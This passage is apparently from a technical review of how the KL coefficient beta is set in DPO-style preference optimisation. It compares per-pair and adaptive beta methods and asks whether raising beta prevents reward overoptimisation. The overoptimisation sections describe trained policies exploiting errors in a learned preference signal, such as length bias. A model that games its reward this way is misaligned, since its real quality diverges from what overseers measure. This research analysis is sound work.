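The constant cancels only if both responses have the same beta. *AdaDPO* (2026) gives the preferred and rejected responses separate coefficients, $\beta_w$ and $\beta_l$, which leaves an intractable remainder of $(\beta_w-\beta_l)\log Z(x)$. It aims to balance the gradients on the two responses, so it can work as a heuristic without this derivation. Varying beta by token causes a similar problem. *Se-DPO* (2026) notes that the constants at each position generally don't cancel, even if the betas are fixed in advance, because the two responses create different contexts for their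 later tokens.

Setting beta separately for each pair causes inconsistency when one prompt appears in several pairs. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, so both reward differences are 1.1. If the first pair has β = 0.1 and the second has β = 0.03, the targets for Δ are 11 and 37 nats. No single KL coefficient produces both targets, because the optimal policy for a given coefficient has the same Δ wherever the reward difference is the same. One nat of log-ratio for B corresponds to 0.1 units of reward in the first pair and 0.03 in the second.

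With a third pair, the implicit rewards can contradict each other. Suppose A, B and C have log-ratios of 10, 0 and −10, and the pairs A–B and B–C both have β = 0.1. A's implicit reward is then 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's, so A's should be 2 higher than C's. But if the pair A–C has β = 0.03, its implicit reward margin is only 0.6.

It is therefore safer to read a per-pair beta as changing both the pair's weight at the start of training, $\beta_i/2$, and the margin that satisfies a given preference, such as $\ln 3/\beta_i$ for a 75% preference. Raising $\beta_i$ increases the weight and reduces the margin.

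Different betas can be consistent with a single reward if the KL coefficient λ is the same for every pair and only the preference noise scale $s$ varies, since β = λ/s. The three pairs above are then consistent if annotators were 3.3 times as noisy when they compared A with C. On this interpretation, beta should be lower for unreliable comparisons but shouldn't depend on the size of the quality gap, which the reward difference already includes.

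If every prompt appears only once, a per-pair beta is also a per-prompt beta and the contradiction can't arise. But the derivation still requires beta to be fixed before training. If beta depends on the current policy, every update follows the gradient of a slightly different loss.

### How ε-DPO chooses a beta

ε-DPO, the method that Lee and colleagues proposed, estimates how the policy would rank each pair if beta were slightly lower or higher. It borrows the logit mixing that Liu and colleagues used for decoding-time realignment, and treats the current policy as the optimum at the current beta. For a small number ε, the estimated logits are

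$$(1+\varepsilon)\,h_{\text{trained}} - \varepsilon\,h_{\text{ref}} \;\;\text{at}\;\; \frac{\beta}{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad (1-\varepsilon)\,h_{\text{trained}} + \varepsilon\,h_{\text{ref}} \;\;\text{at}\;\; \frac{\beta}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

DPO already computes both sets of logits, so the estimates need no extra passes through either model. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. For each pair, compute the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one at the lower, current and higher beta.
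2. If the log-odds fall steadily as beta rises, use β/(1+ε) for that pair. If they rise steadily, use β/(1−ε). Otherwise keep β.
3. Update the policy with the DPO loss, using each pair's own beta.
4. Set β for the next step to the mean of the betas just used.

Suppose the reference policy's log-odds for a pair are 5 and the trained policy's are 12, so Δ = 7. Lee and colleagues used β = 0.01 and ε = 0.01 on UltraFeedback. With those values, mixing the log-probabilities of whole responses gives estimated log-odds of 5 + 1.01 × 7 = 12.07 at the lower beta and 5 + 0.99 × 7 = 11.93 at the higher one. These estimates fall as beta rises, so the pair gets the lower beta, 0.0099. For a second pair with Δ = −3, the estimates rise with beta, so it gets 0.0101. If 90 of the 128 pairs in a batch resemble the first and 38 resemble the second, the next step starts from β = 0.00996.

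In this simplified form, the test depends only on the sign of Δ. Beta goes down for pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly and up for those it ranks wrongly. The actual method mixes logits token by token, which adds a correction. Let $K_w$ be the sum, over the tokens of the preferred response, of the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, and let $K_l$ be the same sum for the rejected response. Differentiating the estimated log-odds shows that, for small ε, beta goes down when

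$$\Delta > K_w - K_l.$$

The correction matters when the responses differ in length. With 0.1 nats of divergence per token, the threshold is 10 nats for a preferred response of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 200, so the pair with Δ = 7 would get a higher beta after all. Two of Lee and colleagues' examples fit this account. A pair with a margin of +30.4, whose preferred response was much longer than the rejected one, got a higher beta. Another with a margin of −12.0, whose preferred response was slightly shorter, got a lower beta.

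At ε = 0.01, the highest and lowest betas within a batch differ by 2%, which barely changes how much each pair contributes to an update. The batch mean can move much further because its changes accumulate. Training on UltraFeedback takes about 470 updates at this batch size. If 75% of pairs lower beta and 25% raise it at every step, beta falls from 0.01 to about 0.001 by the end. With a 60–40 split, it falls to about 0.004.

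ε-DPO is therefore closer to a schedule for one shared beta, which falls faster when the policy ranks more pairs correctly, than to a method that treats pairs differently. The training curves fit this description. With a larger ε, forward KL and the AlpacaEval 2 score both rose faster, although scores early in training tended to be lower. Lee and colleagues suspect that the policy is then still too far from its optimum for the extrapolation to be reliable.

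### Results for ε-DPO and TR-DPO

Lee and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B for one epoch on pairs of the models' own responses to UltraFeedback prompts, ranked by PairRM. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult prompts that also uses a model as judge. The results for Llama 3, in per cent, were as follows:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
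|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| β-DPO | 43.4 | 38.2 | not reported |
| TR-DPO, reference replaced | 42.8 | 47.2 | 32.4 |
| TR-DPO, reference blended | 43.5 | 46.8 | 34.7 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 40.5 | 33.8 |
| ε-DPO | 46.4 | 44.9 | 36.7 |

Only the ε-DPO row comes from Lee and colleagues' own training runs. They copied the DPO and SimPO scores from the SimPO paper and the β-DPO and TR-DPO scores from those methods' papers. For Mistral, two published DPO scores for the same setup differ by almost six points, so a three-point advantage over a copied score is weak evidence. Lee and colleagues also tuned ε and the learning rate together over 12 combinations.

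On Mistral, ε-DPO's length-controlled score was 35.6%, compared with 26.8% for DPO and 32.1% for SimPO. It scored 17.2% on Arena-Hard, higher than DPO (16.3%) but lower than SimPO (21.0%).

*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists AlpacaEval 2 scores for ε-DPO on these two models that are identical to the original ones, so they add little as a replication. Its results on six other benchmarks, which cover instruction following, reasoning and knowledge, are more informative. For Llama 3, the average was 23.5 with DPO, 23.8 with β-DPO and 24.6 with ε-DPO. About two thirds of ε-DPO's gain over DPO came from one reasoning benchmark, MuSR. For Mistral, the average was 16.6 with DPO, 17.3 with β-DPO and 17.1 with ε-DPO.

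In 2024, Gorbatovski and others proposed TR-DPO, which updates the reference policy during training. One variant replaces the reference with the current policy at regular intervals, every 128 steps in Lee and colleagues' runs. The other blends the weights of the two models. Replacing the reference resets every Δ to zero, so pairs that had stopped contributing regain their initial weight. According to Lee and colleagues, the method is meant to counter the flattening of the loss surface as margins grow.

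Moving the reference relaxes the KL penalty. If the policy reached its optimum before each replacement of the reference, every stage would multiply its probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$. After $k$ stages, the policy would be the optimum for β/k relative to the original reference. For a 75% preference at β = 0.1, four stages would increase Δ from 11 nats to 44. Real runs don't converge between updates, but there is still no longer a fixed penalty on the policy's total distance from the original model.

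The best evidence for ε-DPO is that it had a higher win rate than TR-DPO on Anthropic HH at equal KL divergence, because that comparison separates response quality from distance to the reference policy. Lee and colleagues ran the comparison on Gemma 2 2B, with PairRM as the judge.

The evidence that ε-DPO improves on plain DPO is weaker. Lee and colleagues claim that ε-DPO reached a higher best win rate than DPO, but they claim greater efficiency per nat only over TR-DPO. ε-DPO can finish training with a beta below its starting value, whereas the lowest beta they tried with DPO was 0.01. DPO might have reached the same win rate with a constant beta of 0.005 or 0.002, or with one that fell from 0.01 on a fixed schedule.

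### Should beta rise or fall with the margin?

β-DPO and ε-DPO change beta in opposite directions. β-DPO raises it when margins are large. Lee and colleagues found that the pairs for which their test would raise beta had smaller average margins than those for which it would lower beta, as one would expect from a test that mostly follows the sign of Δ.

Wu and colleagues want smaller updates on easily separated pairs and larger ones on closely matched pairs, while Lee and colleagues say that a higher beta strengthens the training signal on confusing pairs. Both arguments can be checked using the gradient weight, βσ(−βΔ). The table holds for an average βΔ between 0 and 1.28, with β-DPO's rule applied to single pairs and ε-DPO's length correction ignored.

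| State of the pair | β-DPO | ε-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked wrongly | lower β, weaker pull | higher β, stronger pull |
| Ranked correctly, βΔ below average | lower β, weaker pull | lower β, weaker pull |
| βΔ between the average and 1.28 | higher β, stronger pull | lower β, weaker pull |
| βΔ above 1.28 | higher β, weaker pull | lower β, stronger pull |

Wu and colleagues are right that a higher beta weakens the update on pairs that the policy already separates well. But the lower beta also weakens the update on closely matched pairs, contrary to their claim. Lee and colleagues are right about wrongly ranked pairs, but their method weakens the pull on pairs that the policy ranks correctly by a narrow margin, which are arguably just as confusing. The changes are also tiny. For a pair with Δ = −10, ε-DPO's higher beta strengthens the pull by about 1%.

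Lee and colleagues support the direction of their beta adjustment with a preference pair whose label looks wrong. A user asks about the singer Bessie Smith, and the preferred response only offers links, while the rejected one attempts a biography. The policy had learned this label with a margin of 88, and they argue that raising beta, as β-DPO would, amplifies the noise. But by the time the margin is that large, the policy has already learned the error, and the saturation factor makes the pair's pull practically zero. A higher beta would shrink that pull further.

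The more important disagreement is about pairs that the model ranks opposite to their label, where ε-DPO relies on the label and β-DPO discounts it. Either approach can be right. In another of Lee and colleagues' examples, the preferred response explains how to make baguettes and the rejected one refers to a guide that it doesn't provide, so the label is sound even though the margin is −43.2. But Wu and colleagues got better results on the same dataset when they dropped the 20% of each batch with the lowest margins, which suggests that many such labels are wrong or unhelpful.

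Later work has not settled whether beta should rise or fall as the margin grows. *CHILLGuard* (2026), which trains a safety filter for Chinese text, raises beta on individual pairs with large margins to prevent overoptimisation. β-DPO also raises beta for larger margins, but Wu and colleagues' rule failed when they applied it to individual pairs.

### SP²DPO: choosing beta from the content of a pair

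SP²DPO avoids the policy's margin altogether. He and colleagues have language models read each pair before training and score how much better the preferred response is. The annotator reports three things: the main kind of difference (safety, factuality, instruction following, reasoning, helpfulness or style), its magnitude $m$ from 0 to 1, and its confidence $c$ from 0 to 1 that the difference is real and the label justified. Beta is then

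$$\beta_i = 0.03 + 0.27\,m_i c_i,$$

which lies between 0.03 and 0.3. The kind of difference doesn't enter the formula. A serious factual error with $m = 0.9$ and $c = 0.9$ gets β = 0.25, and a doubtful difference in style with $m = 0.3$ and $c = 0.4$ gets 0.06.

The default version uses three annotators (Qwen-Max, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) with three prompts each. For each annotator, it takes the median score over the prompts and converts it to a beta, then averages the three betas. The study's 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs required about 540,000 annotations. He and colleagues removed duplicate prompts and fixed the betas in advance, so their scheme meets both conditions for a valid per-prompt beta.

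SP²DPO gives large, clear differences a high beta, and Wu and colleagues' experiment with high-gap data also favoured a high beta. But He and colleagues want stronger updates on such pairs, while Wu and colleagues want more cautious ones. At the start of training, the factual pair has four times the style pair's weight in the gradient, but its target is no further away. If 95% of annotators would agree on the factual pair and 70% on the style pair, the ideal margins are 12 and 14 nats respectively, because multiplying by magnitude cancels most of the effect of the larger reward difference. Interpreting beta as a measure of noise would support the confidence score but not the magnitude score.

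He and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models and report these length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores, in per cent.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.81 | 38.96 | 13.68 | 30.65 |
| Random β between 0.03 and 0.3 | 6.02 | 39.35 | not run | 32.02 |
| DPO, best of three fixed betas | 7.45 | 41.08 | 32.57 | 34.80 |
| SP²DPO, default | 6.82 | 41.02 | not run | 34.19 |
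| SP²DPO, best version | 7.55 | 42.15 | 31.23 | 34.19 |

The default version scored 0.06 to 0.63 points below DPO on all three models where He and colleagues ran it. The best version for each model beat DPO on two of the four models, by 0.10 and 1.07 points. But they chose that version by the reported score, from at least nine combinations of annotator and prompt, compared with only three settings for DPO. A different combination scored highest on each model, so getting the best result still required a search.

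The DPO baseline may also be too weak. Its three betas were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, but earlier sweeps on UltraFeedback found the best value at 0.02 or below. The SimPO paper's best DPO setting for instruction-tuned Mistral and Llama 3 was 0.01, which Lee and colleagues adopted as their starting value.

The comparison with random betas is more favourable. The default version beat them by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.2 points, which suggests that the annotations contain useful information. However, the random betas average 0.165, and the annotated ones may have a different mean. Shuffling the annotated betas among the pairs and training again would remove this difference.

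### Treating beta as a random quantity

Instead of choosing a value for each pair, one can treat it as unknown. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, draw on the mixed logit model from economics, in which people differ in how sharply they respond to the same difference in value. They keep the reward as the plain log-ratio, so all pairs share one scale, and read beta as the strength of a preference. The loss averages the predicted probability over a distribution of betas, which training learns along with the policy:

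$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MixDPO}} = -\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim p(\beta)}\big[\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big].$$

This changes the gradient most for pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong. With DPO at β = 0.1, a pair at Δ = −100 has a pull of almost 0.1, the maximum. With the Gamma distribution that Imai and colleagues start from, which has a mean of about 0.12, the pull is 0.017. In effect, the loss treats a pair that strongly contradicts the policy as a weak preference. MixDPO therefore discounts such pairs, as β-DPO does, but without a negative beta.

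They tested it on PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets designed to capture differences in values between people, and on Anthropic HH. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model with the fine-tuned model it started from on 425 prompts. The table gives length-controlled win rates in per cent for two families of distribution.

| Dataset and model | DPO, β = 0.1 | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
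| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 50.4 | 58.3 | 61.4 |
| PRISM, Llama 3.2 1B | 64.3 | 66.7 | 67.0 |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 36.9 | 41.8 | 46.3 |
| Community Alignment, Llama 3.2 1B | 66.5 | 65.6 | 63.7 |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 72.0 | 56.9 |
| Anthropic HH, Llama 3.2 1B | 71.1 | 73.8 | 52.8 |

The gains with Pythia on PRISM are too large to be chance, but so are the Gamma version's losses of 12 and 18 points on Anthropic HH. Imai and colleagues expect the method to behave like ordinary DPO when preferences are uniform, and the learned variance did shrink on Anthropic HH. However, the mean also settled lower there than on the other two datasets. Learning a distribution can change the average beta as well as the spread, and they ran DPO at only one beta, so either change could explain the gains and the losses.

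### Adapting a margin and leaving beta alone

A method can also keep beta fixed and adjust a separate margin $m_i$ for each pair, with the loss $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_i - m_i)$. The target for a 75% preference becomes $\Delta_i = (\ln 3 + m_i)/\beta$, and one nat of $\Delta_i$ corresponds to the same amount of reward in every pair. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a fixed beta to set the reward scale and another coefficient to set the strength of the margin.

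Liao and colleagues argue more strongly for margins, claiming that beta only rescales gradients, whereas a margin changes where training would stop. For DPO the claim about beta is wrong, since a 75% preference is fitted when the difference between the two responses' policy-to-reference log-ratios is $\ln 3/\beta$, which depends on beta. Their method, RMiPO, builds on SimPO, so it has no reference policy. It sets a smaller margin for pairs in which the preferred response is clearly more specific to the prompt than the rejected one. They measure specificity by how much the prompt raises each response's log-probability.

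RMiPO's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score on instruction-tuned Llama 3 was 49.1%, compared with 46.4% for ε-DPO. But SimPER, which has no beta or margin to tune, scored 48.5%. Across the four models compared, RMiPO and SimPER differed by at most 0.6 points, and SimPER beat ε-DPO on three.

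## Whether raising beta prevents overoptimisation or trades it for underfitting

A developer who raises beta to prevent overoptimisation relies on three premises:

1. A higher beta keeps the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy lower.
2. A policy with a low KL divergence has little room to exploit errors in the preference signal.
3. A beta high enough to ensure this still lets the policy learn most of what the data can teach.

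If the first two hold but the policy learns too little, raising beta has only exchanged overoptimisation for underfitting.

### Does a higher beta keep KL divergence low?

In the broadest test, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit TL;DR summaries, after supervised fine-tuning on the same task. At each size they used DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of beta. SLiC uses the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-\beta\Delta)$, so a pair stops contributing once its Δ reaches 1/β. Each run made one pass through the data in batches of 128, or about 720 updates, and they saved four intermediate checkpoints. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

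Final KL divergence clearly depended on beta for all three losses, but also on model size. The 1B model ended much further from its reference policy than the larger models. KL divergence also rose almost continuously during the epoch, so its final value depended on when training stopped as well as on beta.

Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 sweep, in which KL divergence rose and then fell as beta increased, is consistent with this. KL divergence rose only at betas below about 0.003, which is lower than most DPO runs use. Kruzhilov also used plain SGD, whereas Rafailov and colleagues used RMSProp, which rescales gradients much as AdamW does, so a low beta hardly slowed the start of Rafailov and colleagues' runs.

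With the usual optimisers and betas, raising beta lowers KL divergence from the reference policy for a given model, loss and length of training, but the same beta can give a different divergence with another model or a longer run.

### Quality rises and then falls with KL divergence

In the same experiments, win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference policy increased, for all three losses. Runs with a low beta did best after about a quarter of the epoch, then got worse as their KL divergence kept growing. A quarter of an epoch is about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The timing is approximate because there were so few checkpoints, but the decline began before the model had seen any pair twice, so repeated exposure can't be the cause. Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall for DPO and SLiC when they trained Gemma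 2 2B on Anthropic HH.

To describe the hump they borrowed a formula from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which had fitted it to reinforcement learning against a learned reward model:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Here $R$ is the gain in true quality, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. (Both papers write $b$ as β, but it is unrelated to DPO's beta.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{a/b-1}$, where the gain is $b\,d^*$. The gain returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, which is $e$ times the distance of the peak and $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its KL divergence. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, for example, quality peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats and returns to its starting level at about 55 nats.

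Rafailov and colleagues used win rate in place of $R$. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$, the square root of KL divergence, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls as $d$ increases, but give no particular reason to prefer the formula's logarithm.

They found the same pattern with forward KL, which they estimated from the drop in the log-probability of held-out preferred summaries. As that probability fell, win rates first improved and then declined. A drop in the probability of preferred responses is therefore a warning sign only when it is large.

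IPO with the 6.9B model is the main counterexample, showing little or no overoptimisation at any beta. This may be because IPO tolerates distance from the reference policy better, perhaps owing to its finite target for Δ. It is equally possible that the runs did not go far enough for quality to decline, since IPO stays closer to the reference policy than DPO does at the same beta. The 1B model did overoptimise with IPO, which suggests that the loss alone does not prevent overoptimisation.

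### Exploitation at low KL divergence

A sufficiently low KL divergence from the reference policy strictly limits both the harm and the good that training can do. If true quality is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that the policy's average quality can differ from the reference policy's by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. This limit is 0.1 at 0.02 nats. At 2 nats it is 1, the full width of the scale, so it no longer rules out any change in quality.

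At the larger distances that useful training needs, the outcome depends on which behaviour the policy changes. A KL divergence of one nat is enough to raise the share of responses with a particular flaw from 1% to 36%. Gao, Schulman and Hilton note that a very small but well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget, while other changes increase KL divergence without affecting either the learned or the true reward.

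Length is one example of how this can happen in DPO. For each checkpoint, Rafailov and colleagues sampled summaries for held-out prompts and regressed the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ on the number of tokens. The $R^2$ of this regression is the share of the variation in implicit reward that length accounts for. It was higher for the 1B model than for the larger ones, and at every size it was higher under tighter KL budgets. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a tight KL budget relies on the simplest features that distinguish preferred responses, such as length.

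This finding shows that raising beta doesn't filter out crude features, such as length, while keeping the useful ones. If anything, models learn the crude features first. It doesn't show that tightly constrained models produced longer summaries than loosely constrained ones, because a high $R^2$ at a low KL divergence means only that length explains much of a small change.

Removing the length bias does not prevent overoptimisation either. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to the training objective for the 2.8B model. The penalised model had higher win rates after correction for length, but it did worse than the ordinary model at low KL divergence. It also still overoptimised, possibly more than the ordinary model.

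They also propose a way in which a low beta could make errors spread. A language model trained with DPO can be read as giving a value $q(t)$ to each possible next token $t$. The value of a partial response is then a soft average of the values of the tokens that could follow it,

$$\beta \log \sum_t \pi_{\text{ref}}(t)\, e^{q(t)/\beta}.$$

The soft average is close to the reference policy's average at a high beta and close to the maximum at a low beta. Suppose the reference policy gives 99% of its probability to tokens worth 0, and 1% to a token that the model wrongly values at 1. The soft average is 0.02 at β = 1, 0.54 at β = 0.1 and 0.95 at β = 0.01. At low betas, overvaluing one token that rarely occurs in the data makes the policy favour the tokens that lead to it.

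The explanation is plausible, but Rafailov and colleagues did not test it on language models. Their toy problem, in which a small network learns from a single preference pair, gives it little support. Probability moved to sequences outside the data whether β was 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5, although the runs were noisy.

### Moving along the frontier and shifting it

The curve of true quality against KL divergence for a given model and dataset is often called the frontier. A method can help by stopping at a better point on the curve or by raising the curve, but only the second reduces the conflict between overoptimisation and underfitting.

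*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* includes a direct test of whether a KL penalty prevents overoptimisation or trades it for underfitting. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a learned reward model of the same size, with several penalty strengths, and scored the results with their gold reward model. The gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence, whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would. At equal KL divergence, the penalised policies scored higher on the learned reward model but not measurably higher on the gold model, so the penalty widened the gap between apparent and true quality.

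Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far the policy moves in each update, and this appeared to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, for reasons they could not explain. Still, the experiment gives serious reason to doubt that a KL penalty steers a policy towards the sound parts of a learned reward, because in this setting the penalty only affected how far the policy optimised that reward.

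Better preference information did raise the curve. With larger reward models, the fitted $a$ stayed about constant and $b$ fell. In the earlier example, reducing $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. Training reward models on more comparisons also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, though models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance.

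Fresh labels should help too. If developers split the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model on new comparisons before each stage, the formula predicts an extra gain of $b\,d\log k$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton derive this by assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every stage and that distances add up, and they expect the prediction to fail when $k$ is large.

There is no equally direct test for DPO. The borrowed formula contains KL divergence but not DPO's beta, yet it fits Rafailov and colleagues' win rates well, which suggests that beta mostly moves a model along a single curve of win rate against KL divergence. There is little evidence that a direct alignment method has raised that curve. Lee and colleagues found that ε-DPO beat TR-DPO at equal KL divergence, but they did not claim the same advantage over DPO.

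KL divergence does not measure the amount of optimisation equally well for all kinds of algorithm, so comparisons between them need more care. Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Its gold score peaked and declined at a much lower KL divergence than PPO's, but the two methods looked far more alike when Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted gold score against learned reward.

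### Why a KL penalty is weak where coverage is poor

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence is the wrong thing to penalise. It grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, whereas the damage from errors in a learned reward can grow much faster.

Suppose the preference pairs come from the reference policy, and the implicit reward learned from them has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ on that policy's responses. For another policy π, the average error is at most about $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, where

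$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

This number measures coverage, or how well the training responses represent those that π produces. It is 1 when the two policies are the same and large when π favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives. A policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of 1 in 22,000 has a KL divergence of 10 nats but a $C$ of 22,000. If the implicit reward is typically wrong by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit on this policy's error is about 1.5, which is more than the whole scale.

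**The changed loss.** Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, therefore penalises $C$ itself, which is the chi-squared divergence up to a constant shift and scale. They keep a KL term as well. A chi-squared penalty alone can push the probability of a response to exactly zero, and DPO's step from policy to reward then fails. With both penalties and $\rho = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the optimal policy satisfies

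$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\rho + \log\rho\big) + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

The constant cancels between two responses to the same prompt, as in DPO, and the loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho_w + \log\rho_w - \rho_l - \log\rho_l\big]\Big).$$

This objective differs from DPO only in the two ρ terms outside the logarithms and a clip that stops the reward difference from exceeding twice the largest possible reward.

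The extra terms heavily penalise large increases in probability. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Under χPO's penalty, the largest factor is about ten. The general bound is $1 + 1/\beta$ up to a constant, and solving the equation for a very rare response gives 8.8. For a 75% preference at the same beta, with the rejected response's probability unchanged, DPO's target makes the preferred response 59,000 times as likely, while χPO's makes it 9.7 times as likely.

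χPO penalises large decreases in probability almost the same as DPO does, because the ρ term it adds is negligible when ρ is close to zero. It limits how far a policy can raise the probability of a rare response, but not how far it can lower the probability of a common one.

**The error bound.** Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for χPO. Let π* be any policy to compare with, $C^*$ its coverage number, and $J$ the average true reward. Leaving out constants, the policy $\hat\pi$ that χPO learns satisfies

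$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{C^*\varepsilon^2} \;+\; \beta C^* \;+\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta},$$

with high probability, where $\varepsilon^2$ shrinks in proportion to one over the number of pairs. The second term is the cost of underfitting and grows with beta. The third is the cost of overoptimisation and shrinks as beta grows. With $C^* = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the two are equal at β = 0.025, where each is 0.1 and they sum to 0.2. Doubling or halving beta raises the sum to 0.25.

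Even with χPO's better penalty, beta still trades overoptimisation against underfitting. χPO's advantage is that its guarantee depends on how well the data cover a single good policy. Known guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that the method could choose, and that coverage can be extremely poor because a KL penalty allows probability ratios as large as $e^{1/\beta}$.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses to one prompt. A safe response has a reward of 0.5, and the reference policy gives it half the time. Two rare responses have rewards of 1 and 0, and each has a probability of $1/2n$, where $n$ is the number of pairs in the dataset. A fourth response takes up the remaining probability and has a reward of 0. There is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the dataset. The learner then cannot tell from the data which of the two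 has the reward of 1, and may guess wrong. The following calculation takes $n = 1{,}000$ and assumes a wrong guess.

| β | DPO, probability of the bad rare response | DPO, average true reward | χPO, probability of the bad rare response | χPO, average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | almost 100% | almost 0 | 1.2% | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.43 | 0.3% | 0.48 |
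| 0.15 | 2.6% | 0.47 | 0.2% | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 1.1% | 0.46 | 0.2% | 0.40 |

The reference policy gets a reward of 0.25. At β = 0.05, DPO does far worse because most of the probability moves to a response absent from the data. The safe response falls from 50% to 4% even though the data support it, so this is another way DPO can lower the probability of preferred responses. Raising beta to 0.15 fixes nearly all of this, but raising it further begins to reduce reward through underfitting. χPO also loses reward at high betas, and the loss starts at a lower beta than it does for DPO, but χPO has almost no problems across a wide range of low betas.

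In this small example, a well-chosen beta leaves DPO only 0.03 short of the safe response, so the example doesn't establish Huang and colleagues' stronger claim that in some problems no beta gives DPO an acceptable balance. They rely on a more elaborate construction for that claim, and the common remedy of adding a likelihood term on the training responses to the DPO loss also fails there.

The guarantee requires conditions that real training seldom meets. The pairs must come from the reference policy, preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the network must be able to represent the ideal policy. The omitted constants grow exponentially with the range of the reward. The best beta depends on $C^*$, which nobody knows in advance. Huang and colleagues also prove that if preferences need not come from any reward, no method that learns from a fixed dataset can offer this kind of guarantee.

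### χPO and DPO in practice

Huang and colleagues also compared the two methods on Reddit TL;DR with Pythia-1B. Both methods used the same learning rate, and GPT-4o judged the final checkpoint of each run against a baseline. The table gives win rates in per cent, with standard errors over three seeds.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
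| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

DPO collapsed at the lower beta and χPO didn't, which agrees with the theory. But χPO still overoptimised, losing eight points between two and four epochs at β = 0.05.

The best results of the two methods differ by less than one standard error. A badly chosen beta or an overlong run hurt χPO much less than DPO, but χPO did not clearly improve on DPO with a sensible beta and one epoch of training. At the same beta, χPO ended much closer to the reference policy, so DPO with a higher beta might have been just as stable over four epochs. Huang and colleagues take the lower KL divergence as a sign of a better balance, but they do not show that χPO achieves a higher win rate at the same KL divergence.

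### Beta compared with early stopping

The DPO column also shows why developers can't rely on beta instead of deciding when to stop training. A beta of 0.05 was adequate for one epoch, but it did not keep the policy from drifting, and the win rate fell by 18 points over the next three. Lengthening a run without raising beta in effect loosens the constraint on the policy.

Stopping early can rescue a run whose beta is too low, but only within limits. In Huang and colleagues' two-epoch runs, DPO's performance peaked after about half an epoch. At β = 0.005, however, one epoch was far too long, and a developer would have had to stop very early, when the learning rate was still changing and results varied a lot between seeds.

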